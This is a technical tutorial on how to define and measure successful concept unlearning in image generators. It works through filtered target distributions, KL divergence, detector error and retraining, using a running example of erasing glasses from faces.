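# What it means for unlearning to succeed in generative image models: matching a filtered target while blocking the erased concept

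## What success means: two requirements on a generator's outputs

Concept unlearning changes a trained image generator so that it stops producing a chosen kind of picture but still produces everything else as before. The concept may be a painter's style, a cartoon character, a celebrity's face, nudity, or something as small as a pair of glasses. In principle, a developer could delete the offending pictures from the training data and retrain from scratch. For large models, this is too expensive to repeat with every request, so researchers modify the trained model instead. Whether a modification has worked depends on what is required of the modified model's outputs, and researchers usually make that requirement precise by treating the generator as a probability distribution.

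### Generators as probability distributions

An image generator turns random numbers into pictures. Over many runs, some kinds of pictures are common and others are rare, while most possible arrangements of pixels almost never appear. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph, defines deep generative models as neural networks that learn a probability distribution over data such as images and generate new examples by sampling from it. If a face generator puts 10% of its probability on faces with glasses, then in the long run one in ten of the faces it generates will have them.

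A generator that takes a text prompt has one such distribution for each prompt. In their survey of the field, *Generative Model Unlearning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write it as P(y | x), the probability of output y given input x. The same concept can be rare under one prompt ("a portrait of a man") and nearly certain under another ("a librarian with thick glasses"), so a claim about a prompted model has to include the prompts it covers.

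Three generator designs are common in the unlearning literature. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network, which is trained to tell the generator's pictures from real ones. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress images into short codes and rebuild images from them, and makes new pictures from random codes. A diffusion model, the design behind Stable Diffusion, starts from noise and removes it over many steps until a picture remains. For an evaluator, the designs differ mainly in how well one can compute the probability of a given picture. A GAN has no formula for it, and VAEs and diffusion models provide only a bound or an approximation, so in practice most evidence about any of them comes from counting and comparing samples.

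### Why developers change the model and do not only filter its outputs

The motives for unlearning are partly legal. *TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026) cites the right to erasure in the European Union's data protection law, along with copyright, trademark and safety constraints that can oblige a company to suppress a concept after training. Some of the harms are severe. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material received 67,000 reports of AI-generated material in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023.

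The simplest remedy would be to leave the generator unchanged and add a filter, a classifier that checks each finished picture and discards the bad ones. This can work well on a company's own servers, although Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) note in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* that safety filters rely on predefined patterns and that suitably worded prompts get around them. A more basic problem arises when the developer hands over the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Kong and Chaudhuri (2022) observe in *Data Redaction from Pre-trained GANs* that the developer then cannot control whether anyone runs the filter. A filter also takes memory and time after deployment, while a change to the generator itself need not.

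In *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), Black Forest Labs similarly acknowledges that others can run its open-weight FLUX image models without its oversight, sometimes on consumer hardware, and that it cannot withdraw every copy once a flaw is found. The company therefore fine-tunes the models before release to suppress certain concepts. It reports that this cut vulnerabilities to producing sexual imagery of real people without their consent, and of children, by 77–98% compared with earlier versions. An outside firm tested the models with nearly 4,000 prompts, and human labellers classified the outputs.

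The same document also shows the limits of the argument. Black Forest Labs supplies filters as well, and its licences for the most capable models require their use. It credits ordinary moderation at deployment with removing nearly all of the remaining vulnerabilities. Its tests could not directly measure whether a user could undo the suppression by further training, which takes few resources. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite a figure of hundreds of thousands of small add-on files, each specialising a model for some purpose, trained in one month on a single hosting platform. Unlearning still has an advantage over a filter because the change is in the weights themselves, so restoring a suppressed concept takes at least some data, computation and know-how, whereas leaving a filter switched off takes no skill.

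### The two requirements

First, the unlearned model's outputs should follow the filtered target, which is the original model's output distribution with the forbidden images removed and the rest scaled up so that the probabilities sum to one. Images unrelated to the concept should keep their original proportions to one another. Second, the model should no longer produce images in the forbidden set, written Ω.

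For example, suppose the task is to erase glasses from a model that generates faces without a prompt, and that 100 faces from the original model divide as follows.

| | With glasses | Without glasses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 7 | 43 | 50 |
| Women | 3 | 47 | 50 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The forbidden set contains every face with glasses. The original model's concept rate, the share of its images that show the concept, is 10%. Removing the ten with glasses from every hundred faces leaves 43 men and 47 women. An unlearned model that met both requirements would keep that ratio, generating about 48 men and 52 women in every hundred faces, all without glasses.

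A model that matched the filtered target exactly would also meet the second requirement, because the target contains no glasses. Both requirements are needed because no real model matches the target exactly, and approximately meeting one can hide a complete failure to meet the other.

A model can meet the second requirement and still be useless. One that outputs only grey static never shows a pair of glasses, so its concept rate is zero. This is a practical concern, and Choi, An and colleagues (2026) designed the method in *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* partly to keep the erased class from collapsing into low-quality or noise-like pictures. George and colleagues hold that a model which forgets the concept but spoils harmless pictures has not approximated unlearning.

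The first requirement alone has the opposite weakness, at least when the test is closeness to the target. Ninety of the original model's hundred faces already belong to the filtered target. If only one face in a thousand had glasses, the original model would be almost indistinguishable from the target by any overall measure of distance, even though nothing had been erased.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence, with the example's numbers

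Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the standard measure for this kind of comparison. For distributions P and Q it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

which means: draw images from P, ask of each how many times likelier it is under P than under Q, and average the logarithms of the answers. The result is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. It also depends on the order of P and Q.

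Let P be the filtered target and Q the unchanged original, in which 10% of faces have glasses. Every face without glasses is 100/90, or about 1.11, times as likely under P as under Q, so the divergence is ln(100/90), or about 0.105. If only one face in a thousand had glasses, it would be about 0.001. Both figures come entirely from faces without glasses being slightly too rare under Q. Faces with glasses contribute nothing because the divergence averages only over images that P produces, and P never produces faces with glasses.

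When the order is reversed, the average runs over the original model's own images. A tenth of these have probability zero under the target, so the divergence is infinite. It would still be infinite if only one face in a million had glasses. This direction therefore enforces the second requirement strictly, but it gives the same value for a nearly perfect model as for an untouched one.

The table below gives both directions for four candidate models. The third produces only women without glasses, in the same relative proportions as the original model.

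| Candidate model | Concept rate | KL(target ‖ model) | KL(model ‖ target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unchanged | 10% | 0.105 | infinite |
| Static only | 0% | infinite | infinite |
| Women without glasses only | 0% | infinite | 0.65 |
| Exact match to the filtered target | 0% | 0 | 0 |

In *Temper-Then-Tilt*, Block, Mohri and colleagues (2026) build their theory of unlearning around the first row's problem. They define two separate errors. The retain error, KL(target ‖ model), can be small even when the model still assigns non-negligible probability to forbidden material. The forget error averages the gap between target and model over samples typical of that material, where the retain error is insensitive. They prove that reweighting a model's outputs with a well-trained classifier reliably recovers the retained material, but can still let forbidden material through when its distribution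 is sharply concentrated, as with a few memorised items. Their experiments use language models, but the theorems concern generative models in general.

The third row shows that some definitions of success are too loose. Choi and colleagues' formal goal is for the probability of the forbidden region to go to 0 and that of the retained region to go to 1. Static fails this test, but the women-only model passes it, as would a model that always produced the same acceptable face. (Their training objective also penalizes drift from the original distribution, so the method is stricter than the formula.) *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) states its requirements in terms of sets. For an ordinary prompt, every image from the unlearned model should be one that the original could have produced, so the model that repeats one face passes again. For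 a prompt that names the concept, the two models' outputs should not overlap at all, which is stricter than filtering. If the original sometimes produces an ordinary wheat field when prompted for "Van Gogh style", the filtered target keeps that image but the set-based rule forbids it. Requiring the unlearned model's distribution to match the filtered target avoids both problems, because it fixes both which images may appear and how often each should appear.

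Moon, Cho and Kim (2023) carried out a real version of the glasses example in *Feature Unlearning for Pre-trained GANs and VAEs*, erasing glasses from StyleGAN, a GAN trained on photographs of faces. In samples of 10,000 images, the share with glasses fell from 6.16% to 0.19%, so the second requirement is nearly met. The evidence on the first is weaker. FID, a measure of the distance between two sets of images, rose from 20.86 to 23.86 against the training photographs. The outputs therefore moved somewhat away from those photographs, but the photographs include people with glasses, so a perfectly filtered model might have moved a little too.

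### Detectors

Moon, Cho and Kim used a classifier to label 10,000 faces, and almost every reported concept rate relies on some such detector. A detector may be a classifier, a model that takes both images and text, or a person. It labels each image as inside or outside the forbidden set, and it makes mistakes. Suppose a glasses detector catches nine of the ten faces with glasses in the running example and wrongly flags two of the ninety without. It reports 11 faces with glasses instead of 10, so its total is off by only one. Given 100 faces from a perfectly unlearned model, the same detector would still flag about two. A measured concept rate of 2% could therefore mean complete success, but nobody could tell without knowing the detector's error rates.

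For the *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon and colleagues used a celebrity detector with a stated accuracy of 98%, but their general-purpose detector correctly identified only about 83% of test images for both cartoon characters and artistic styles. Suriyakumar and colleagues explain that attempting to generate child sexual abuse material is illegal in the United States and several other jurisdictions, whatever the purpose, so they examine a model's internal activations and produce no images. The two requirements still define success for this material, but researchers in those jurisdictions cannot lawfully check them by generating images.

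### The order of an evaluation

Feng and colleagues trace much of the confusion in published comparisons to papers that never specify the target properly: which inputs might bring it out, what the model should preserve, and how to recognise the concept in an output. These decisions come first because every later number depends on them. An evaluation then runs in this order:

1. Define the forbidden set and write down the filtered target that follows from it. For glasses this already means deciding about sunglasses, and about spectacles pushed up onto the forehead.
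2. Choose what to compare the unlearned model with. The options include filtered samples from the original model and a retrained model, one trained from scratch on data without the concept.
3. Choose a detector, measure its errors on labelled images, and count how often the concept appears before and after unlearning.
4. Measure the distance between the unlearned model's outputs and the chosen reference.
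5. Look for damage that an overall distance can hide, such as harm to similar concepts or a shifted balance between men and women.
6. Try prompts and other inputs from outside the main evaluation, including some that people have designed to bring the concept back.
7. Judge the two requirements separately, against limits fixed before the measuring began, and only then give a verdict on the model.

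## Defining the filtered target distribution

Let p(x) be the probability that the original model produces image x, and let m be its concept rate, which is the total probability of the forbidden set Ω. The filtered target, written p*, is

p*(x) = p(x) / (1 − m) if x is outside Ω, and 0 if x is inside Ω.

Anyone with the original model and a reliable detector can sample from p* without unlearning anything, by generating images and discarding any in Ω until one falls outside it. This takes 1/(1 − m) attempts per accepted image on average. In the glasses example m is 0.1, so a hundred acceptable faces take about 111 attempts.

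The original model generated men and women equally often, but the filtered target is 47.8% men. More of the men wore glasses, so filtering out images with glasses removes more men than women. An evaluator who expects an even split after unlearning is testing for a different target.

For a model that takes prompts, each prompt has its own m and its own filtered target. The images are filtered separately for each prompt, because pooling them first would change the balance between prompts. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and that out of 100 images each, the first yields 1 forbidden image and the second yields 99. Pooling all 200 images and then filtering leaves 99 images from the first prompt and 1 from the second. The filtered target keeps the prompts equally common, so an evaluator who wants 100 reference images for each has to generate about 101 for the first and about 10,000 for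 the second. If a prompt always yields the concept, m is 1 and the filtered target is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

### Why this is the closest clean distribution

Many distributions avoid Ω, including the women-only model from the table of candidates. We choose p* because it changes the original model least, in the following sense.

Take any distribution q that never enters Ω. Outside Ω, p(x) equals (1 − m) · p*(x). Substituting this into the divergence of q from the original gives

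KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) · ln( q(x) / p(x) )

= Σ q(x) · ln( q(x) / p*(x) ) + ln( 1/(1 − m) )

= KL(q ‖ p*) + ln( 1/(1 − m) ).

The last term is the same for every q. The other term is zero when q equals p* and positive otherwise. So p* is the unique closest distribution to the original among those that assign zero probability to Ω. Its distance from the original, ln(1/(1 − m)), is the smallest change that can completely erase the concept.

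When m is 0.1, the minimum divergence from the original model is about 0.105. The women-only model's divergence is 0.755, because dropping the men adds 0.65. A clean model that draws men and women equally often has a divergence of 0.106, barely above the minimum. When m is 0.99, the minimum rises to 4.6, because the model must avoid nearly everything the original drew.

This result is standard. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves it for language models whose outputs a checker marks as valid or invalid, and identifies p* as an I-projection, a term from information geometry. *Strictly Constrained Generative Modeling via Split Augmented Langevin Sampling* (2025) proves it for continuous data such as images, although its printed formula for the minimum omits the logarithm.

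The argument depends quite a lot on the choice of KL. The order must be KL(q ‖ p), because KL(p ‖ q) is infinite for every clean q, since p produces forbidden images that q never does, and so it cannot rank them. Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, would not single out p*. Erasing glasses frees 10% of the probability, and the total variation distance is the same however that 10% is shared among the remaining images. A model with 43% men and 57% women is as far from the original as p* is (0.1), and so is the even split. Of these, KL favours p*, which shares the freed probability in proportion to the original probabilities.

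A more direct reason to want proportional sharing is that an unlearning request concerns only the forbidden images, so it gives no reason to change the odds between two permitted ones. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the filtered model p* is the only model respecting the constraint that preserves all of these odds, so a permitted output that was five times as likely as another under the original model remains exactly five times as likely.

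That makes p* a sensible definition of minimal change, but not a prediction of what retraining would produce. *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram, 2025) applies the same remove-and-rescale rule to an image classifier's labels. It finds that classifiers retrained without cars mostly label cars as trucks, rather than spreading the lost probability proportionally across the remaining labels.

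### A soft version with an average limit

A hard filter requires a yes-or-no decision about every image, and a neural network cannot easily learn to give any image a probability of exactly zero. George and colleagues therefore relax the problem. They give each image a nonnegative score E(x) that grows with the evidence that the image shows the concept. Their target is the distribution closest to the original, in KL divergence averaged over prompts, among those whose average score is at most δ.

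The usual way to solve such a problem is to add the score to the objective with a multiplier β. For a single prompt the quantity to minimise is

KL(q ‖ p) + β · Σ q(x) · E(x) = Σ q(x) · ln( q(x) / ( p(x) · exp(−βE(x)) ) ).

Write Z for the sum of p(x) · exp(−βE(x)) over all images, and let

p_β(x) = p(x) · exp(−βE(x)) / Z.

Then the quantity equals KL(q ‖ p_β) − ln Z. Since Z does not depend on q, the minimum is at q = p_β, as before. This solution multiplies each image's original probability by exp(−βE(x)) and rescales the results so they total one. If the original distribution already meets the limit, β is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise, β is set so that the average score is exactly δ. Images with a score of zero keep their relative odds, as they do under the hard filter.

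Each prompt has its own Z, but all prompts share one β because the limit applies to the average over prompts. As a result, the concept can remain common on prompts that name it even when it becomes rare on others. Let E be 1 inside Ω and 0 outside. The tilt then divides the odds of a forbidden image by e^β, which is about 148 for β = 5. If glasses appear in 10% of a prompt's images, the odds fall from 1:9 to about 1:1,300, and the concept rate falls to about 0.07%. If they appear in 99% of the images, the odds fall from 99:1 to about 2:3, and the concept rate is still about 40%.

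An average can hide this. If one prompt in a hundred is of the second kind and the rest are of the first, the average concept rate after the tilt is about 0.47%. A model that matched the soft target perfectly would meet a 0.5% limit and still draw glasses in two out of five images when a user asked for them. Reducing the concept rate for that prompt to 0.1% would require a β of about 11.5.

In theory, the remedy is to limit the worst case. Feng and colleagues' general formulation requires the risk of forbidden output to stay below a threshold under the worst of a family of prompt distributions, including paraphrases and other transformed requests. However, it measures distance from the original model only on prompts that should keep working, with extra weight on those close to the concept. On a prompt that names the concept, it requires only that the concept be absent, so even an image of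 grey static would meet the requirement.

The filtered target is still defined for prompts that ask for the erased concept, but it may not be what anyone wants. For "a librarian with thick glasses", it contains only the one picture in a hundred where the original model left out the glasses. Those pictures may be good pictures of librarians, or they may have other faults too. An evaluator should look at some of them before treating them as the standard. A developer who dislikes them can specify a replacement concept, but can then no longer claim minimal change on those prompts.

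### The threshold in the score

In practice George and colleagues compute the score with CLIP, a neural network that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. They compare each image with a few short descriptions of the concept and average the similarities to get a number s. The score is

E = 0 if s ≤ τ, and E = λ · ( exp(k(s − τ)) − 1 ) if s > τ.

Here λ sets the strength (it absorbs β), k sets how steeply the penalty rises, and τ is the threshold. The threshold is necessary because CLIP gives every image some similarity to Pikachu, with a slightly higher score for another yellow cartoon animal than for a truck. Without a threshold, the penalty would apply to every image, and the tilt would favour trucks over cartoon animals even though neither is forbidden. When George and colleagues removed the threshold in their Pikachu experiment, accuracy on related characters fell from 76%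 to 8%.

They recommend placing τ at the 90th to 95th percentile of the scores of harmless images from the original model, and use 0.20 for styles, 0.21 for objects and 0.22 for characters. This leaves 5–10% of harmless images above the threshold, where they lose some probability. The formula also leaves forbidden images some probability, especially those that score just above τ. With τ = 0.22, k = 10 and λ = 5, the largest strength in their search, an image with s = 0.23 keeps 59% of its weight before rescaling, one with s = 0.25 keeps 17%, and one with s = 0.30 keeps 0.2%. With λ = 1, the image with s = 0.30 keeps 29%. A model could match this target exactly and still show the concept fairly often if many images of the concept scored only a little above τ.

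As the penalty β grows, the soft target p_β approaches the hard target p*. Dymetman proves that p_β converges to p* in total variation and in KL(p* ‖ p_β), while KL(p_β ‖ p*) stays infinite for every finite β. But a real network can usually only approximate p_β, and a large β changes which approximation training tends to produce.

Dymetman's toy example has five possible outputs with probabilities 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25%, and only the first three are permitted. The filtered target gives those three 20%, 44% and 36%. One candidate model is close to this target but puts 7% of its probability on forbidden outputs. A second puts only 2% on forbidden outputs, but 88% on a single permitted output. The first is 0.07 from the target in total variation, and the second is 0.54 from it. Yet the training objective ranks the second higher once β passes about 16, because a small difference in forbidden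 probability then outweighs a large loss of variety. Dymetman studies language models trained with right-or-wrong rewards, but the objective has the same form as the soft filter with E equal to 1 on Ω. An evaluator who sees an extremely low concept rate should therefore check whether the permitted images are limited to a few types.

### Weighting images by a classifier's probability

Another way to soften the filter is to weight each image by a classifier's probability that the concept is absent. If p(c|x) is the probability that image x shows concept c, then by Bayes' rule the original distribution conditional on the concept being absent is proportional to p(x) · (1 − p(c|x)). If the classifier is always certain and right, this is the hard filter. Block and colleagues use the same weighting, with a classifier that estimates the probability that a sample belongs to the material to keep.

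*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) describes an influential early method whose stated aim is a different distribution, proportional to p(x) / p(c|x)^η, where the strength η is 1 by default. Both weightings fall as p(c|x) rises, but they are not equivalent. The table shows the weight each gives an image.

| p(c\|x) | Weight 1 − p(c\|x) | Weight 1 / p(c\|x) |
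|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

Relative to an image with p(c|x) = 0.01 (second row), both weightings make an almost certain case of the concept (last row) 99 times less likely than before. They differ on the top two rows, where both images are harmless and the difference between 0.1% and 1% may be little more than classifier noise. The weight 1 − p(c|x) changes the relative odds of these two images by less than 1%. The weight 1 / p(c|x) changes them tenfold, and at η = 2 it would change them a hundredfold.

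In the glasses example, suppose the classifier assigns a probability of 0.99 to every face with glasses, 0.01 to men without them and 0.001 to women without them, perhaps because more of the men in its training data wore glasses. Weighting by 1 − p(c|x) gives a concept rate of 0.11% and leaves men at 47.5% of all faces, close to the target's 47.8%. Weighting by 1 / p(c|x) lowers the concept rate further, to 0.02%, but reduces men to about 8% of faces.

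Gandikota and colleagues do not compute these weights directly. A diffusion model works by predicting the noise in a partly formed picture, and that prediction is proportional to the gradient of the log-probability, the direction in which the picture would become more likely. Taking the gradient of the log of p(x) / p(c|x)^η, and using Bayes' rule to replace the classifier with the model's own conditional predictions, gives a training target for the noise prediction:

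(prediction without a prompt) − η · [ (prediction with prompt c) − (prediction without a prompt) ].

They train the model to produce this output whenever the prompt is c. The implied target for a prompt that names the concept therefore starts from what the model generates with no prompt, whereas the filtered target starts from what it generates under that prompt. The two targets would differ even with a perfect classifier and perfect training.

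Negative prompting applies the same formula during generation. A user enters "a mustache" in a second text box, and the sampler steers away from it. In *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024) analyse why this can go wrong. First, p(x) / p(c|x)^η may not be a distribution. Where a good classifier assigns the concept a probability near zero, the weight grows without limit, and the total over all images can be infinite. Second, the steering tends to be strongest on images unrelated to the concept, which it should leave alone.

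Koulischer and colleagues start from 1 − p(c|x) instead and obtain the same steering direction multiplied by the odds p(c|x) / (1 − p(c|x)). The multiplier is about 0.01 for a picture with a 1% chance of showing the concept and 99 for one with a 99% chance, so there is almost no steering when the concept is unlikely to appear. In a one-dimensional test with exact probabilities, this version recovered the distribution with one peak removed, while ordinary negative prompting missed it completely. They caution that negative prompting may not fail as badly in high dimensions.

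They also removed single classes from a generator of small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10), and compared the resulting mix with an ideal in which the removed class never appears and the other nine appear equally often. When very few images of the removed class remained, their method stayed closer to this ideal than two alternatives for all four classes reported. Their tests on Stable Diffusion used only five prompts and no detector to confirm that the unwanted object was gone.

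*Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) points out that the odds are extremely sensitive when the estimate of p(c|x) is close to 1. A change from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the multiplier from 99 to 999. Implementations, including that of Koulischer and colleagues, therefore cap the estimate. The target can still be defined using 1 − p(c|x), but a sampler built on that definition will only approximate the target, so an evaluator cannot infer success from the formula a method starts with.

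### How much a close match can leak

Suppose an unlearned model q approximates p*, and let ℓ be the share of its outputs that still fall in Ω. The total variation distance between q and p* is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of images. Since p* assigns zero probability to Ω, ℓ can be no larger than this distance. For example, if the distance is at most 0.01, at most 1% of the model's outputs fall in Ω.

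KL from the target to the model also limits the leak, and it splits in a useful way. Let q′ be the model's own outputs after filtering. Outside Ω, q(x) equals (1 − ℓ) · q′(x), so

KL(p* ‖ q) = ln( 1/(1 − ℓ) ) + KL(p* ‖ q′).

The divergence KL(p* ‖ q) has two parts. One depends only on the leak, and the other only on how far the proportions of the permitted images differ from the target's. If 1% of outputs leak and the permitted images match the target's proportions exactly, the divergence is about 0.01. The reverse divergence, KL(q ‖ p*), is infinite for any leak.

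A small KL(p* ‖ q) guarantees a small leak, but blocking still needs a separate requirement because the divergence combines leakage with errors in the rest of the distribution, and the two can differ greatly in importance. When the erased concept is glasses, a model that never produces them but generates an even split of men and women, instead of the target's split, has a divergence of about 0.001. A model with the right split that leaks glasses in one face in a thousand has the same divergence. For glasses, the difference between these models may not matter. If the concept is a real person's face in sexual imagery, an error in the split is acceptable and a leak is not.

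The leak and the overall divergence also need limits of very different sizes. A developer might need a leak below one in 100,000. To guarantee that through the overall divergence, the divergence would have to be below 0.00001, and an error of 0.2 percentage points in the proportion of men would be enough to reach that limit. The balance of harmless images doesn't need to be that exact, so it is far easier to set a loose limit on the divergence and a strict one on the leak, and to measure each separately.

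Dymetman concludes that the reverse direction, KL(q ‖ p*), can be used to compare models only if they are already fully clean. Ordinary language models never are, because they give every possible sequence some probability. A practical definition therefore needs a second number that stays finite.

### Two definitions with two numbers

Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, propose one such definition. Let p₁ be the distribution to forget and p₂ the one to preserve. A distribution q satisfies (α, ε)-distributional unlearning if

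KL(p₁ ‖ q) ≥ α and KL(p₂ ‖ q) ≤ ε.

Allouah and colleagues apply this to training data. They ask which examples to delete so that the edited dataset is far from p₁ and close to p₂, and they prove matching bounds on the prediction errors of a model trained on it. The same inequalities can describe a generator's outputs if p₁ is the original model's distribution over forbidden images, rescaled to sum to one, and p₂ is the filtered target.

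The threshold α limits how much of the unwanted distribution p₁ the unlearned model q can retain. Suppose q = w · p₁ + (1 − w) · r, where w is the weight of the retained copy and r is some other distribution. Then q(x) is at least w · p₁(x) for every image x, so the ratio p₁(x)/q(x) is at most 1/w, and the average of its logarithm, KL(p₁ ‖ q), is at most ln(1/w). If the divergence is at least α, then w is at most e^(−α). An α of 4.6 rules out any copy with a weight above 1%, and an α of 6.9 rules out any above 0.1%. The unchanged model in the glasses example has a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3, so an α below that would require no removal.

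The parameter α does not limit the concept rate. A model could stop generating men with glasses but still generate women with glasses as before. Because p₁ includes men with glasses, KL(p₁ ‖ q) would be infinite and the model would pass for every α, even though 3.2% of its faces have glasses. Passing means that the model no longer reproduces the full original mixture of forbidden images, but part of that mixture may survive intact.

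When the two distributions overlap, a high α can be the wrong goal. Allouah and colleagues work out the trade-off for bell curves of equal width. Up to α = KL(p₁ ‖ p₂), removal requires no loss of preservation, because p₂ itself is that far from p₁. Beyond that point, the least possible ε is (√α − √KL(p₁ ‖ p₂))². If p₂ is at a divergence of 4 from p₁, demanding α = 9 forces ε up to at least 1, because the edited curve has to move past p₂, away from p₁. This asks for more forgetting than the ideal result would show. With a sharply defined Ω, this conflict disappears because the filtered target is already at infinite divergence from p₁.

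Block and colleagues' retain error is the same preservation measure. Their forget error is the average of |p*(x) − q(x)| over images x drawn from p₁. The target is zero inside Ω, so this is the average probability that the model still gives to typical forbidden images. The error is finite, equals zero for a clean model, and detects the women with glasses.

If p₁ is uniform over Ω with density h, the forget error is h times the leak. For a single memorised picture, h is 1, so the forget error equals the leak. But for a concept spread evenly over a million pictures, h is one in a million, and even a model with no unlearning has a forget error close to zero. The forget error therefore depends on how much probability is left on particular images, so it suits memorised items better than broad concepts such as glasses.

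The theorems on classifier reweighting show that if the classifier's average log-loss exceeds the best possible by d, the retain error is at most d/(1 − m), but the forget error can grow in proportion to h. In the theorems' worst case, the classifier errs only on forbidden images. With m = 10% and d = 0.01, it gives each face with glasses a 9.5% chance of being acceptable, and about 1.05% of the reweighted model's faces have glasses, regardless of h. A high h concentrates the leaked probability on the same few pictures, so the model would generate a memorised photograph repeatedly.

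Their remedy is to flatten the original distribution before reweighting it, by raising each probability to the power 1/T with T above 1. This weakens the dependence on h, but it also changes the odds between permitted images. With T = 2, an image that was four times as likely as another becomes only twice as likely. Block and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting increase in retain error and treat the choice of T as a compromise between the two effects.

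The next table applies both definitions to the glasses example, treating its four groups of faces as the only possible outputs.

| Model | Concept rate | KL(target ‖ model): ε, or retain error | KL(p₁ ‖ model): α | Forget error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unchanged | 10% | 0.105 | 2.3 | 0.058 |
| Only men's glasses removed | 3.2% | 0.033 | infinite | 0.0097 |
| Correct mix, 1% leak | 1% | 0.010 | 4.6 | 0.0058 |
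| No glasses, even split | 0% | 0.001 | infinite | 0 |
| Filtered target | 0% | 0 | infinite | 0 |

On α, the model with a 3.2% leak scores the same as the target and better than the model with a 1% leak. The forget error ranks the models correctly here, but the first two leaks differ by a factor of three while their forget errors differ by a factor of six, because the model in the second row leaks only the rarer kind of forbidden face. For a concept defined by a set of images, the simplest second number is the concept rate, with a limit for each kind of prompt and a separate limit for prompts that name the concept.

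## Choosing what to compare the model with

Testing an unlearned model against the filtered target requires reference images. Filtering the original model's outputs supplies them directly, but much of the literature uses a different reference. Some researchers retrain a model without the concept. Others edit the concept out of each image and keep the rest, or choose a replacement concept for the model to draw. In the running example, 50 of every 100 faces are men, and seven men and three women wear glasses. The references differ in what replaces those ten faces.

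| Reference | What replaces the ten faces with glasses | Share of men | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered outputs | More faces without glasses, in their original proportions | 47.8% | The original model and a detector |
| Retrained model | Whatever the network learns from the remaining photographs | Unknown until training ends | The training data, labels for the concept and the computing power to train again |
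| Edited images | The same ten people without their glasses | 50% | A way to remove glasses and nothing else |
| Replacement concept | Whatever the developer chooses | Depends on the choice | A decision about what to draw instead |

A model can match one of these references exactly and score badly against another.

### Filtered outputs

Filtering requires no training and takes little compute unless a prompt nearly always produces the concept. Its main weakness is that the detector can miss images containing the concept. The glasses detector described earlier catches nine of the ten faces with glasses and wrongly flags two of the other ninety. It therefore passes 89 of every hundred faces from the original model, one of which has glasses. This gives the "clean" reference a concept rate of about 1.1%, and a model that matched it perfectly would leak at the same rate. Somebody has to look through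 a sample of the reference to find such errors, because rerunning the detector would only pass the same images again.

Kong and Chaudhuri argue for a similar reference. They call the task data redaction and the set of forbidden images the redaction set. A developer can specify this set as a list of images, a checker that accepts or rejects any image, or a classifier with a threshold on its probability. The goal is a generator that has learned the distribution of the training data restricted to images outside the set.

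The filtered target, by contrast, starts from the original model's distribution, which can be far from that of the training data. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, whose ten categories are equally common, the original model was a GAN that reproduced those proportions badly. Their classifier labeled 16.8% of its images as deer and only 1.5% as cars. Suppose a developer wants to erase airplanes, which made up 12.9% of the model's images. Filtering them out of the model's outputs leaves 1.7% cars, while filtering them out of the training photographs leaves 11.1%. A model that generated more cars after unlearning would have moved closer to the photographs and away from the filtered target. That may be an improvement, but the developer asked only to erase airplanes, so an evaluator should not count it as successful unlearning.

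Kong and Chaudhuri continue the GAN's training with different examples. The second network, which learns to tell real images from fake ones, is now given only permitted photographs as real, and its fakes include forbidden images alongside the generator's own. They prove that the best possible generator under this training produces exactly the restricted distribution. Real training falls short of that, and a larger share of forbidden images among the fakes blocks the concept better but worsens the match to the restricted distribution. When they cut this share from 20% to 5% for airplanes, the concept rate rose from 1.3% to 4.3%, while FID improved from 33.7 to 26.9.

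### Retrained models

A retrained model shows what the same network would have produced if the concept had been left out of its training data. This is the natural standard when the complaint is that a company trained on material it had no right to use. But retraining takes more compute than producing any other reference, and the retrained model may still be able to generate the concept.

Kong and Chaudhuri show this with a model that can only fit a bell curve. The data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the forbidden set is everything beyond ±1.5, which covers about 13.4% of the distribution. They draw 80 samples, delete the forbidden ones and refit the curve to the mean and variance of the rest. In their plot, the new curve still has considerable density in the forbidden region.

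With unlimited data, the size of the leak follows from a standard formula. Write a for the cut-off, φ(a) for the height of the original curve there, and Φ(a) for the area to its left. The variance of the data that remain is

1 − 2a·φ(a) / (2Φ(a) − 1) = 1 − 0.389/0.866 ≈ 0.552,

so the refitted curve has a standard deviation of 0.743. The cut-off of 1.5 is now 2.02 standard deviations from the mean, and about 4.3% of a bell curve lies beyond that distance. Retraining has reduced the forbidden share from 13.4% to 4.3%, so the retrained model fails the blocking requirement.

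Matching the mean and variance minimises KL(target ‖ model) among all bell curves, so the refitted curve is the closest one to the filtered target. Its divergence is 0.070, against 0.143 for the original curve, and the leak accounts for 0.044 of the 0.070. Every bell curve gives the forbidden region some probability, so no choice of training data could make this learner block it completely. Image generators are far more flexible, but they also produce images unlike any single training example, so a network that had seen only bare faces, and spectacles on a shop shelf, might still generate a face wearing spectacles.

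Kong and Chaudhuri also compared redaction with retraining on CIFAR-10, erasing one category at a time. They redacted for 30 epochs, or passes through the training data, and retrained for 200. They then used a classifier to count how many of 50,000 generated images fell in the erased category.

| Erased category | Original model | After redaction | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplanes | 12.9% | 1.2% | 6.2% |
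| Cars | 1.5% | 0.08% | 0.14% |
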